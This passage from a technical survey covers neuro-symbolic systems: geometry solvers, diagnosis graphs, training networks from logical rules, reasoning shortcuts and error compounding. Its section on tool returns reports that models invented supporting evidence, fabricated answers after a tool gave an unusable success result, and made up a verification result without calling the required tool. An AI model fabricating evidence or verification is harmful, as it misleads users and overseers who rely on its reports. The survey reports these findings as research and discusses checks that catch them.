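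AlphaGeometry's engine alternates between applying Horn rules about geometry and doing algebra on angles, ratios and distances. The algebra step treats each known equality as a linear equation, so it can derive b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d. AlphaGeometry runs many attempts at once, keeping the 512 most promising sequences of points, generating 32 continuations of each, and stopping after 16 rounds.

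The engine also produced the training data. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, had the engine derive everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. If a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, that point became an example of a useful construction. This gave 100 million proofs, 9 million of which contained such points.

AlphaGeometry returns very little to its language model. The model's input includes the problem and the points proposed so far, but none of the engine's deductions. A failed round only prompts the model to propose another point, so in principle it could generate the whole list of points before the engine runs.

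### Which part earns the gain

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced the language model with simple programs. Their system, HAGeo, draws the diagram numerically and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint lying on a circle. It picks up to six such points, runs the engine, and tries a new selection if the proof fails. They also tried adding points at random. The table compares the two systems on the same 30 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

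| Engine and settings | Source of new points | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine without algebra | none | 7 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | none | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | GPT-4 | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | fixed human heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, 2 rounds instead of 16 | trained model | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, 8 sequences instead of 512 | trained model | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, 20% of the training data | trained model | 21 |
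| AlphaGeometry, no pretraining on ordinary proofs | trained model | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, no fine-tuning on constructions | trained model | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry, full system | trained model | 25 |
| HAGeo's engine | none | 15 |
| HAGeo's engine | random points | 25 |
| HAGeo's engine | numerical heuristics | 28 |

The first two rows show how much the engine matters, since adding algebra alone doubles the score. The trained model then adds 11 problems to AlphaGeometry's engine, and four of those depend on having more than two rounds. The model never receives the engine's deductions, so none of this gain comes from returning them. They did help as training data, since the model solved four fewer problems without pretraining on them.

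Random points did as well as the trained model, which suggests that repeated attempts with a fast engine can replace much of what the model learned. But the systems differ in more than how they choose points, because HAGeo's engine is about 20 times as fast and can also handle two names for the same point. Duan and colleagues also found a false step in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. Rejecting that proof would lower AlphaGeometry's score to 24.

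Better proposals matter more on harder problems. Duan and colleagues collected 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings. HAGeo solved 263 of them with 2,048 attempts per problem, random points solved 204, and AlphaGeometry solved 177 with a much smaller search than in its original tests. Of the 71 problems of middle difficulty, HAGeo solved 29, while random points and AlphaGeometry solved 13 each.

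*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a system with no neural network could solve 21 problems, compared with AlphaGeometry's 25. The system relies on Wu's method, an algebraic technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27, so the two approaches fail on partly different problems.

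### Showing the model the engine's deductions

AlphaGeometry 2 has a real return path for facts. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, add an "analysis string" to the language model's input. It contains three lists:

- facts that the engine can derive from the premises
- further facts that it could derive if the goal were also true
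- further facts that hold in a numerical drawing but that the engine can't derive in either case

The second list, which works backward from the goal, may suggest what a proof should aim for. The third may show where a new point is needed. For example, if four points lie on a circle in the drawing but the engine can't prove it, adding a point that connects them could supply the missing step.

The system also runs several searches in parallel, with different models and settings, and shares facts between them. When an attempt fails, the system saves the facts the engine proved to a common database, except those about points that only that attempt introduced. If one search adds the midpoint D and proves that two of the original angles are equal, every other search can use that equality without constructing D.

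AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems covering all olympiad geometry from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for the original. The 15-problem gain can't be attributed to the analysis string, because other parts of the system changed too. Its language can express 88% of the problems, up from 66%, and its engine takes about 3.4 seconds on a set of hard problems that took the old one nearly 20 minutes. It also has a larger model, about three times as many training theorems, and the parallel searches. Chervonyi and colleagues report no ablation that removes only the analysis string.

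Without a search tree, a model that always gave its single most probable answer solved two of the 26 problems that need a new point. Drawing 32 varied samples raised this to nine. The other 17 therefore needed more search, whatever the deductions contributed. A direct test of the analysis string would keep the model, engine and search fixed and swap in the string from a different problem. If the number of solved problems barely changed, the model would not be using the string.

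### One typed state for both sides

OMNI-GEO returns even more to the model. *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver in which the engine and the language model extend the same store at every step. The store holds typed conditions, equations, the goal and a provenance record. The model receives the current conditions, known values, equations and hints about useful subgoals, and produces a plan. A second call turns the plan into at most three actions, which can apply a theorem, add a construction or assert an equation.

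OMNI-GEO's admission gate checks each action's types and names, rejects duplicates and inconsistencies, and blocks equations that simply state the answer. If the model outputs a statement that the engine can't yet derive, OMNI-GEO marks it as an *open obligation*. The engine can reason from it, but the provenance record keeps the mark until a later derivation proves it. A correct final answer can therefore depend on an unproved statement, so accuracy alone doesn't show how many proofs are complete.

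At each new state, a controller chooses whether the engine or the model should propose the next steps. It picks the source with the higher value of

average return + 1.5 × √(log(1 + N) / (1 + n))

N is the total number of attempts so far, and n is the number from the given source. The return measures progress toward the goal and is zero if the source produced no admissible step. Suppose the engine has had eight attempts with an average return of 0.4, and the model has had two with an average of 0.3. The formula gives 1.17 for the engine and 1.64 for the model. The controller therefore tries the model again despite its lower average, because two attempts are weak evidence.

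With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, OMNI-GEO averaged 90.8% over three benchmarks of plane, analytic and solid geometry. The same model answering directly averaged 70.5%, but it had only one call per problem, while OMNI-GEO could make several and search for ten minutes. The ablations give a better idea of what each part contributes:

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.8% |
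| Fixed schedule instead of the controller | 85.7% |
| No admission gate | 83.3% |
| Problem translated in one pass | 81.3% |
| No constructions or equations from the model | 71.5% |

Removing the model's proposals, which go from the network to the engine, causes the largest loss. The one-pass row is more relevant to the return path. In the full system, the model translates a problem in stages, and a critic checks the translation using feedback from the parser and the engine. The critic distinguishes, for example, an undeclared point from a goal that the conditions leave undetermined, and specifies which line to add or replace in the next pass. Without this process, the system loses 9.5 points, which suggests that error messages help, although translating in stages may account for part of the gain.

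No ablation removes only the engine's deductions from the model's input. OMNI-GEO solved 21 of the 30 olympiad problems, fewer than AlphaGeometry or HAGeo's random points did, though it used fewer than 200 theorem rules and no special training. So the geometry results are much stronger evidence for fast engines, broad search and good proposals than for showing deductions to the model.

### Letting the store direct an investigation

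In geometry, the model can see the whole problem from the start. But a doctor or engineer diagnosing a problem has to decide which test to run next, and a store can help with that choice. *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding the most likely cause of a patient's symptoms or a computer failure. Its store is a graph of symptoms, evidence and hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a confidence, and links record which evidence supports or refutes it.

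A small program, a state machine, finds the hypothesis with the highest confidence at the current level of detail and prompts the language models to investigate it. Suppose "spinal infection" has a confidence of 0.6 and "autoimmune disease" has 0.3. If the gap is large enough and enough findings support infection, the program moves on to particular kinds of infection. If a scan then lowers the confidence in infection below that of autoimmune disease, the program deletes the more specific hypotheses and goes back up a level.

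On 138 medical cases, a human expert judged that Graph of States found the exact diagnosis in 39.9%, compared with 26.1% for the best baseline, which cost six times as much per case. On 150 computer failures, it found the exact cause in 70.7%, compared with 34.0%. All systems used GPT-5.1. Luo and colleagues had removed 12 medical cases whose official answers they considered wrong or impossible to derive. For two of the three removals they explain in detail, they refer to their own system's answer, so the selection may have favoured it slightly.

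With a language model as the judge, the full medical system scored 31.9% in the ablations. It scored 19.6% without the instruction to focus on the leading hypothesis, 18.1% with organised text in place of the graph, and 12.3% when either the graph or the state machine was removed. A single model reasoning step by step, with neither, scored 21.0%, which is higher than all the ablated versions. Removing a part must therefore disrupt the rest of the system, so the drops overstate what each part adds. They still suggest that directing the investigation matters, since the version without the focus instruction kept its graph and lost over a third of its score.

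In one case, a baseline model's working diagnosis was a spinal infection. When a scan showed no sign of one, the model invented swelling in the bone marrow to support the diagnosis. Graph of States marked the infection as refuted and moved on, but then chose unhelpful tests and ran out of attempts. Luo and colleagues found invented evidence in 22.2% of the baselines' failures and none of their own system's. But the language model still sets the confidences, so if it fails to register that a finding contradicts the leading hypothesis, the state machine will keep directing it to the wrong place.

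### Does the network use what it receives?

*An AI Called Winter* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes Winter, a language-model agent that posts on the social network Bluesky. Winter writes facts and rules in Datalog, a logic language, and runs them with an engine called Soufflé. After automatic moderation restricted Winter for posting too much, it wrote rules to limit its replies and began running them before each post.

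Lemmer-Webber asks whether Winter might be like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its audience's body language. Quinn Wilton, who runs Winter, confirmed that the Datalog program executes and that Winter's behaviour seems to change afterwards. At Lemmer-Webber's suggestion, Winter also wrote a post about whether the queries matter, which says that some do and others are "ritual". In one case the limit was four replies and the query returned three, so the rule allowed another, but Winter reconsidered anyway. Running the query may have prompted Winter to reconsider even though the result didn't require it. Wilton's observation and Winter's own account can't settle the question, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced its output.

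Changing the returned facts is a better test. For each question, a builder should run the network several times under each of these conditions:

| Returned facts | What a change in the output would show |
|---|---|
| the true facts again | how much the output varies by chance |
| none | the return has some effect |
| facts from another question | the content matters, not just the presence of a return |
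| one plausible false fact | the output follows that particular fact |

In the family story, the false fact could be grandparent(Ann, Max). If the network still reads "her grandson" as Cid, it may have ignored the engine or worked out the answer from the story. The builder should therefore include questions where the premises are in the store but not in the network's input. For Winter, the builder could report one reply when there were five, and five when there was one. If neither false count changes how often Winter posts, the counts aren't controlling its behaviour.

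### What false returns reveal

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran such a test on 14 language models. Their code executor, which the models used for arithmetic, is the closest case to a symbolic engine. An error of 25%, for example, would turn a true result of 200 into 250 or 160, sometimes with a minus sign. The models gave the false value as their final answer 35.5% of the time with errors of up to 100%, and still did so 24.5% of the time with larger errors.

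The models could usually do the arithmetic themselves. On problems they answered correctly without a tool, they replaced the right answer with the tool's false result in 33.5% of cases. For false search results, the rate was 56.4%. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the false search results.

Six models adopted 40.2% of the false calculations when a tool call returned them, but only 1.8% when the same outputs appeared as information from the user. Search results showed no such difference. The conditions also differed in whether the models could use tools, so the format may not be the only cause. Still, testing a return path by typing facts into the prompt could give a very misleading picture of how a model treats the same facts when a tool returns them.

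Reading a correct value doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In runs where two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict at least 87.9% of the time and the correct value at least 64.2% of the time. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of such answers warned the user.

A low rate of adopting false facts is useful only if the model also accepts true ones. *MemToC* (2026) tests both on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four of the five models followed a correct tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases, but kept their own correct answer against a wrong tool in only 6.5% to 17.1%, so they mostly accept whatever they receive. Models can also ignore a correct tool. *Magnet* (2025) reports a model that could still give a fixed date from its training after a tool had returned today's date. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*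 (2026) found that a model's own answer differed from the tool's result in 49.8% of test cases.

Stronger models can also rely too much on a tool that appears to have checked something. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), none of eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, questioned a tool's result for a physically impossible arrangement. In another, a model made up a verification result without calling the required tool.

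Missing results need clear labels. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave models tool outputs that were empty, damaged or otherwise unusable. When the tool reported an error, the models never answered dishonestly. When it reported success but returned an unusable value, they answered dishonestly in up to 45.3% of cases. An engine that can't derive Cid's maternal grandmother should therefore return "no derivation found" instead of an empty list marked as a success.

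Returning a reliability score with each fact may have less effect than a builder would expect. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told the models to take them into account. The models adopted the false results 71.5% of the time when the label was 0.10 and 73.7% when it was 0.95. The labels "Low" and "High" worked slightly better, with adoption rates of 70.3% and 74.9%. If a fact is too uncertain to use, having the program withhold it is safer than relying on the network to discount it.

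An instruction to verify conflicting results helped more with calculations, where it reduced adoption of false results from 40.2% to 30.4% without lowering accuracy on correct ones. Monitoring the network's activations may also catch some of the remaining errors. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three open models just after they received a calculation. The classifiers distinguished true results from false ones almost perfectly, even though the models often repeated the false ones. A similar classifier could stop a suspicious turn before the network writes its answer to the store, if the loop has access to the network's activations.

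## Using derived facts to train the network

A returned fact can correct one answer, but the network will misread similar photographs unless the engine's results also change the network's weights. One way to do this is to make the engine's calculation differentiable, so that an error in the final answer produces an adjustment for every score used to compute it. In *abductive learning*, the engine instead works out which labels would have made the answer right, and the network trains on those labels.

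Both methods can learn from labels for final answers alone, which are often much cheaper to collect than labels for every intermediate fact. But a correct answer can come from wrong facts, and training on it can teach the network to keep predicting them.

### From a sum back to two digits

The standard test is digit addition. Each training example is a pair of handwritten digit images, labelled with their sum but not with the individual digits.

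DeepProbLog, first described in *DeepProbLog* (2018), handles this task by adding *neural predicates* to ProbLog. A neural predicate is a relation whose probability comes from a network. With clearer names, the program has two lines:

```
nn(digit_net, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
total(Left, Right, Sum) :- digit(Left, A), digit(Right, B), Sum is A + B.
```

The first line links the relation `digit` to a network that scores the ten possible digits for an image. The second defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits.

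*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* gives the example of an image of 0 and an image of 1, with the label 1. For the first image, the network gives 0 a score of 0.8 and 1 a score of 0.1. For the second, it gives 0 a score of 0.2 and 1 a score of 0.6. The correction then reaches the network in four steps:

1. The engine adds up the two ways to get a sum of 1, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.
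2. The loss is −log 0.50, or about 0.69. Its slope with respect to the probability of the sum is −1/0.50 = −2.
3. The engine multiplied the score for "the first image is 0" by 0.6 and the score for "the first image is 1" by 0.2. Multiplying these by −2 gives slopes of −1.2 and −0.4, so raising the first score reduces the loss three times as fast.
4. Backpropagation carries these slopes through the network to its weights, as in ordinary training.

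The ten scores for an image must add up to 1, so they can't all rise. Training pulls each score towards its share of the explanations that work. Reading the images as 0 and 1 accounts for 0.48 of the 0.50, so the target for "the first image is 0" is 0.96, and the target for "the first image is 1" is 0.04. The digits from 2 to 9 get a target of 0 because no pair that contains them adds up to 1.

### What the rule saves in labels

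The 2019 experiments compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that predicts the sum directly. The table gives the share of sums that each predicted correctly.

| Labelled pairs | DeepProbLog | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 67% | 24% |
| 3,000 | 92% | 78% |
| 30,000 | 97% | 93% |

The ordinary network has to learn a sum for each of 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to tell ten digits apart. With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's result varied by about 25 points between runs, so some runs did much worse than the average. Only DeepProbLog was given the rule for addition, so the comparison also measures the benefit of having that rule.

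DeepProbLog's network could be reused on a harder task. After training on single digits, it got 93% of sums of two-digit numbers right with no further training, while an ordinary network got 61% after training on 15,000 examples of the harder task. DeepProbLog was also less affected by wrong labels. When random numbers replaced 60% of the training sums, it still got 93% right on single digits, compared with 53% for the ordinary network.

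Pretrained image models can now read handwritten digits without any of this training, so these results are of historical interest. The saving in labels matters more for concepts that no existing model recognises well.

DeepProbLog saves the circuit for each training example, so it prepares each circuit only once. In its largest program, a simplified poker game, preparing the circuit took 1.3 seconds per example, while running the network and the circuit took 0.05 seconds.

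### Correcting the labels instead

Another differentiable method, the *semantic loss*, penalises a network for the probability it puts on combinations that break the rules. After training, the network can predict without the engine, which is faster but doesn't guarantee that its predictions obey the rules. Logic Tensor Networks, which are also differentiable, replace the rules with fuzzy operators.

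Abductive learning doesn't need a differentiable engine, so it can use an ordinary solver or a table of kinship rules. Suppose the network classifies two images as 3 and 5, but their labelled sum is 9. The engine searches for the smallest change that makes the digits add up to 9, which could be changing the 3 to a 4 or the 5 to a 6. The network then trains on the corrected pair as if a person had labelled it, and the cycle repeats.

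The smallest correction may be wrong. Suppose the images show 3 and 6. The network gives the first image 0.6 for 3 and 0.3 for 4, and the second 0.7 for 5 and 0.2 for 6. If the program breaks the tie by multiplying scores, it chooses 4 and 5 (0.21) over 3 and 6 (0.12), replacing the correct 3 and keeping the incorrect 5. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) points out that later rounds can reinforce such a mistake, because the network used to choose the next correction has already trained on this one.

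A softer version keeps every consistent pair and weights each by its probability. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) shows that this update follows the gradient of the log-probability that the network's labels satisfy the rules. The semantic loss uses the same quantity, which gives the targets of 0.96 and 0.04 in the earlier example. The two approaches therefore differ mainly when the engine commits to one correction.

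*Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025) applies abductive learning to predicting the effects of altering genes. The system first trains a network on labelled data, then revises the network's predictions on unlabelled data when they conflict with a knowledge base. The rule in digit addition is certainly right, but a genetic knowledge base can contain errors and disagree with the data. A system that always revised predictions to match the knowledge base would train the network on some of its errors.

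### Right answers from wrong concepts

The network that reported a red light for every pedestrian had learned a reasoning shortcut. The simplest case uses the rule y = c1 xor c2, which gives 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. Suppose the network reads every image of 0 as 1 and every image of 1 as 0:

| Images | Network's reading | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
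| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that has swapped its concepts gets every concept wrong but still answers every question correctly, so final accuracy can't distinguish it from the correct network. A larger test set or cleaner labels would not help, because the two networks give the same answer to every question.

The DeepProbLog paper reports the same problem with pictures of two coins, labelled only "same" or "different". Two networks each had to classify one coin as heads or tails. Four solutions fit the labels equally well, because either network can read either coin and heads and tails can be swapped. Of 100 runs, 11 reached the expected solution, 33 reached one of the other three, and 56 reached none of the four.

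Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm if the system only answers the question it was trained on. But a two-way loop keeps facts in a shared store so that many rules can use them. If another rule tests whether both digits are 1, the network that swaps 0 and 1 will get (0, 0) and (1, 1) wrong. A rule that adds the digits will return 2 for two zeros. An explanation that cites the network's concepts will also be false, even when the answer is right.

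Shortcuts can also undermine safety checks. An engineer might prove that a car always stops when its network detects a pedestrian. If the network's "pedestrian" concept responds to red lights instead, the proof is still valid but doesn't show that the car stops for pedestrians.

### When the rules leave several solutions open

Shortcuts are possible when different combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. In the xor task, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give 1. A network that reads both images together can map each of the four pairs to either pair with the same answer. That makes 2⁴ = 16 mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If one network reads each image separately, the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1, because reading every digit as the same value would always give the answer 0.

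Marconato and colleagues describe a simplified driving task with three yes-or-no concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. Only one of the eight combinations permits the car to go, and the other seven all mean "stop". An unrestricted network could therefore map each of those seven to any of the seven and still make every decision correctly, which allows 7⁷, or 823,543, different mappings.

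Addition is much safer if the same network reads each image separately. Two copies of the same digit d add up to 2d, which is different for every digit, so these pairs determine how the network must read each one. But the training data have to include enough pairs. If they contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every alternative.

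Developers can check for such alternatives before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a solver the rules and the intended meanings and have it search for any other assignment that satisfies the rules. In one example, four network outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3. The rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy them, but two well-chosen labels are enough to rule out the unintended ones. Fixing the first output as 0 leaves two assignments, and also fixing the second as 1 leaves only the intended one.

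Checking only whether two concepts can trade places can miss larger rearrangements that the rules allow. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three digits in a cycle, where each must be one more than the last and 0 follows 2. Rotating all three digits satisfies the rules, even though swapping any two breaks them. They also prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method checks every large rule set quickly. Their check mostly assumes one output per concept, which excludes networks that merge two concepts, although the solver can also search for those.

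### How training locks in a choice

The rules determine which solutions are possible, but not which one the network learns. Gao and Jiang study this in a simplified form of abductive learning that trains only the network's last layer. The xor task shows why poor initial predictions can be hard to correct. Suppose the two images show 1 and 0, so their xor is 1, but the network gives the first image a 0.2 chance of being 1 and the second a 0.8 chance.

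1. The correct reading, (1, 0), has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The swapped reading, (0, 1), has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Together they make 0.68.
2. The new target for "the first image is 1" is 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06. Training therefore pushes the score down from 0.2, further from the truth.
3. To recover, that score would have to rise past 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the two readings always add up to 0.5, whatever the other score is. But training with small enough steps only ever increases the total, so it can't go from 0.68 back down to 0.5.

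Gao and Jiang prove a general version of this. If any two consistent sets of labels differ in at least two places, and the network's probability of satisfying the rules exceeds one half, its current labels are fixed, and later changes to how the optimiser scales its updates can't alter them, within limits on the step size. New labels for the concepts themselves could still change them, because they would change what the network is training towards.

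They also found that ordinary training with SGD and with Adam, two standard methods for updating weights, produced different explanations of the same data. A developer who changes the optimiser to save time could therefore change what the concepts mean.

Another of their results limits what a check like Takemura's can guarantee. Even when only the true labels satisfy all the rules, training can get stuck at a solution that breaks some of the rules. This failure is easier to detect than a shortcut because some of the final answers will be wrong.

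### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the coin task, five extra labelled examples raised the share of runs with the expected solution from 11% to 40%, and ten raised it to 92%. Using more than 20 made no further difference. But the coin task has only two concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong, so ruling out every shortcut could require labelling every combination.

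*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses a few labelled examples per concept as *prototypes*. The network turns each image into a vector and chooses the concept whose prototype is nearest. The paper reports significant improvements in concept learning on arithmetic, shape patterns and driving images. The method needs images of the same concept to have similar vectors, which is more likely for digits than for a concept such as "dangerous junction".

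Training on several tasks at once can help if the tasks rule out different mistakes. With only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 in the data, adding a label for whether the first digit is larger still allows the network to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Adding the product instead still allows it to swap 4 and 5, because order affects neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product and write that only the intended reading then remains, which isn't quite right for these two pairs. Using the sum, the comparison and the product together leaves only the correct reading.

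A *reconstruction loss* requires a second network to redraw the image from the concepts. If the first network labels both 2 and 5 as 4, the label doesn't show which digit to draw, so the loss stays high. The loss doesn't prevent the first network from swapping 0 and 1, because the second network can learn to draw a 1 whenever the concept is 0. Redrawing a street scene from "pedestrian" and "red light" is also far harder than redrawing a digit.

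The table compares these remedies with two less demanding ones and with ensembles. In entries about benchmarks, "worked" means that Marconato and colleagues list the remedy as preventing all shortcuts on that benchmark.

| Remedy | Main cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | people label intermediate facts | worked on arithmetic and two visual logic benchmarks, but not on driving |
| Prototypes | a few labels per concept | same pattern as concept labels |
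| Several tasks | final labels for every task | worked on arithmetic, untested on the others |
| Reconstruction | a second network and harder training | worked on arithmetic, untested on the others |
| Separate reading of each object | a way to isolate the objects | cuts xor shortcuts from 15 to 1, but failed on one visual logic benchmark |
| Reward for varied predictions | almost none | can prevent collapse to one concept, but failed on driving |
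| Ensemble | usually 5 to 10 networks | removes no shortcuts, but shows which concepts are ambiguous |

The driving benchmark is the closest of these to a real application, and none of the remedies tested on it prevented every shortcut, although *Right for the Right Reasons* still improved the driving concepts. Success on digit benchmarks is weak evidence that a remedy will work on harder tasks.

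An ensemble is useful when labels are scarce. A method called bears trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for finding different solutions. In the driving task, one network might mistake pedestrians for red lights and another might mistake red lights for pedestrians, while all agree on green lights. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. People can then label the concepts on which the networks disagree. In tests, this took fewer labels than asking about the concepts a single network was unsure of. Agreement is weaker evidence that a concept was learned correctly, because all the networks may have found the same shortcut.

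NeSyDM achieves a similar effect with one network, a diffusion model that fills in concepts step by step and so can represent dependencies between them. It matched or beat bears on calibration and on concept accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. In a loop, either method could mark ambiguous concepts before they enter the store, so the admission gate would hold them for review.

Large pretrained models are another source of concept labels. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to separate many basic concepts, such as colours and shapes, but they cite studies in which such models got even basic visual concepts wrong. A builder who uses these models should still check a sample of the labels against the images.

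### Weak and misleading gradients

Training can also fail before it reaches any solution. In the xor task, let p and q be the network's scores for each image being 1. The probability that the digits differ is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

and its slope with respect to p is 1 − 2q. An untrained network starts near q = 0.5, where the slope is almost zero, so the label produces hardly any correction. This may be part of the reason why 56 of the 100 coin runs found no solution.

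Rules with many conditions can cause a similar problem. If a rule has ten conditions with scores of 0.5 each, and the loss is 1 minus their product, the loss's slope with respect to each score has a size of only 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the product, the size is 2 however many conditions there are. With the Łukasiewicz operators, the slope is zero unless the ten scores average more than 0.9. With the minimum operator, training changes only the lowest score.

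Some concepts may also receive much less training signal than others. Marconato and colleagues describe a task where the label is the larger of two digits. If all digits are equally common, the larger one is 9 in 19% of pairs and 0 in only 1%. The network therefore learns 9 more easily than 0, even though a label of 0 means that both digits are 0.

A network can also satisfy a rule by making its condition false. "If P, then Q" holds whenever P is false, and *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this failure from swapped meanings because the network may never learn Q at all. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, trace it to the usual fuzzy formula for a rule, where x is the score of P and y is the score of Q:

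1 − x + xy

A network trained on the rule that a parent is older than their child might give two strangers a score of 0.05 for "parent" and 0.5 for "older". The slope of the rule's score is −0.5 for "parent" and 0.05 for "older", so training pushes the "parent" score down ten times as hard as it pushes the "older" score up. A store of 100 people has 9,900 ordered pairs, and few of them are parent and child. Thousands of irrelevant pairs can therefore train the network to predict that nobody is anyone's parent. Switching from fuzzy logic to probability doesn't solve this, because the formula also gives the exact probability of the rule when P and Q are independent.

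He and colleagues demonstrated the effect with four groups of points, each with its own colour and shape. The network had labels for shape and a single rule linking blue and circles. It predicted the colours correctly at first, but after training with the rule it never predicted blue. In one of two versions, it also got shapes wrong, although the training data labelled them.

To correct this, He and colleagues give less weight to examples that already nearly satisfy the rule, either by ignoring losses below a threshold or by squaring the losses. Squaring multiplies each slope by twice the loss, so an example with a loss of 0.05 keeps a tenth of its influence, while one with a loss of 0.5 keeps all of it. They report better results than with the unmodified losses, especially when the rules were incomplete or labels were few.

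DeepProbLog's addition task avoids this problem because the engine has to derive the labelled sum, which it can't do if the conditions are false. But when the sum is also an image, the network can classify every digit as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. DeepProbLog added a term that rewards varied predictions across a batch of images. With a weight of 2 on this term, the network still classified every digit as 0. With a weight of 4 it sometimes learned the digits, and with 8 it always did.

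## Running the loop for many turns

When a loop runs for months, earlier turns change the store, and perhaps the network weights, that each new turn starts from. A false entry in the store can therefore gain support from conclusions drawn from it and become a premise for more false entries.

### Counting the same evidence again

Suppose a letter suggests that Ann is Bob's mother. The store had no evidence either way, so the prior probability is 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The letter's wording is four times as likely if she is his mother as if she isn't, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 0.8. On the next turn, a program adds "Ann is probably Bob's mother" to the network's input, and the network writes the relation to the store again. If the store treats this as a new observation worth as much as the letter, it multiplies the odds by 4 again:

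odds after m counts = prior odds × 4^m

Counting the same evidence twice gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, and counting it three times gives 64 to 1, or 0.985, although no new evidence has arrived since the letter. Of 1,000 relations with a true probability of 0.8, about 200 are false. After three counts, the scores imply that only 15 are false, and an admission gate with a threshold of 0.95 would admit all 1,000. Giving repetitions less weight only delays this. If each one doubles the odds instead of quadrupling them, the score takes twice as many repetitions to rise as far.

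Separating strength from confidence doesn't solve the problem either, because the formula in *PLN and NARS* raises confidence with every repetition. OmegaClaw, a language-model agent covered in a later section, has had inflated beliefs of this kind.

An agent's own actions can also keep a false belief from being corrected. In an example from *Belief Memory* (2026), an agent's requests to an online service time out several times, so it stores the conclusion that the service has failed. It then avoids the service and never gets the successful reply that would show the belief is wrong. *Belief Memory* proposes storing several explanations with probabilities, including a temporary limit on requests, so the agent has a reason to try again.

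### When conclusions become premises

False conclusions can also spread without double counting. Suppose 95% of the premises are correct, errors are independent, and each conclusion needs two premises and is correct only when both are. After one turn, 0.95², or about 90%, of the conclusions are correct. If each later turn uses only the previous turn's conclusions as premises, the share falls to 81% after two turns and 66% after three. After t turns it is 0.95 to the power 2ᵗ, because each conclusion depends on 2ᵗ original premises.

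Real stores are usually more accurate than this, because most turns also use premises that come directly from a source, and because errors that occur together affect fewer conclusions than independent ones. A conclusion can also be true by luck when a premise is false. If the network misidentifies Bob, Ann may still be Cid's grandmother through another child. If a tenth of the conclusions with a false premise are true anyway, accuracy after three turns is 75% instead of 66%.

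The model also leaves out corrections from outside. Let a be the share of correct premises. One turn produces a share a² of right conclusions and 1 − a² of wrong ones. To keep the new conclusions as accurate as the premises, checks have to remove this share of the wrong ones:

1 / (1 + a)

If the checks remove no right conclusions and no conclusion is true by luck, they have to catch 51% of the errors to keep accuracy at 95%. Keeping it at 80% means catching 56%, and keeping it at 66% means catching 60%. A less accurate store therefore needs better checks just to avoid getting worse, which is a good reason to start correcting early.

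### NELL's loss of precision

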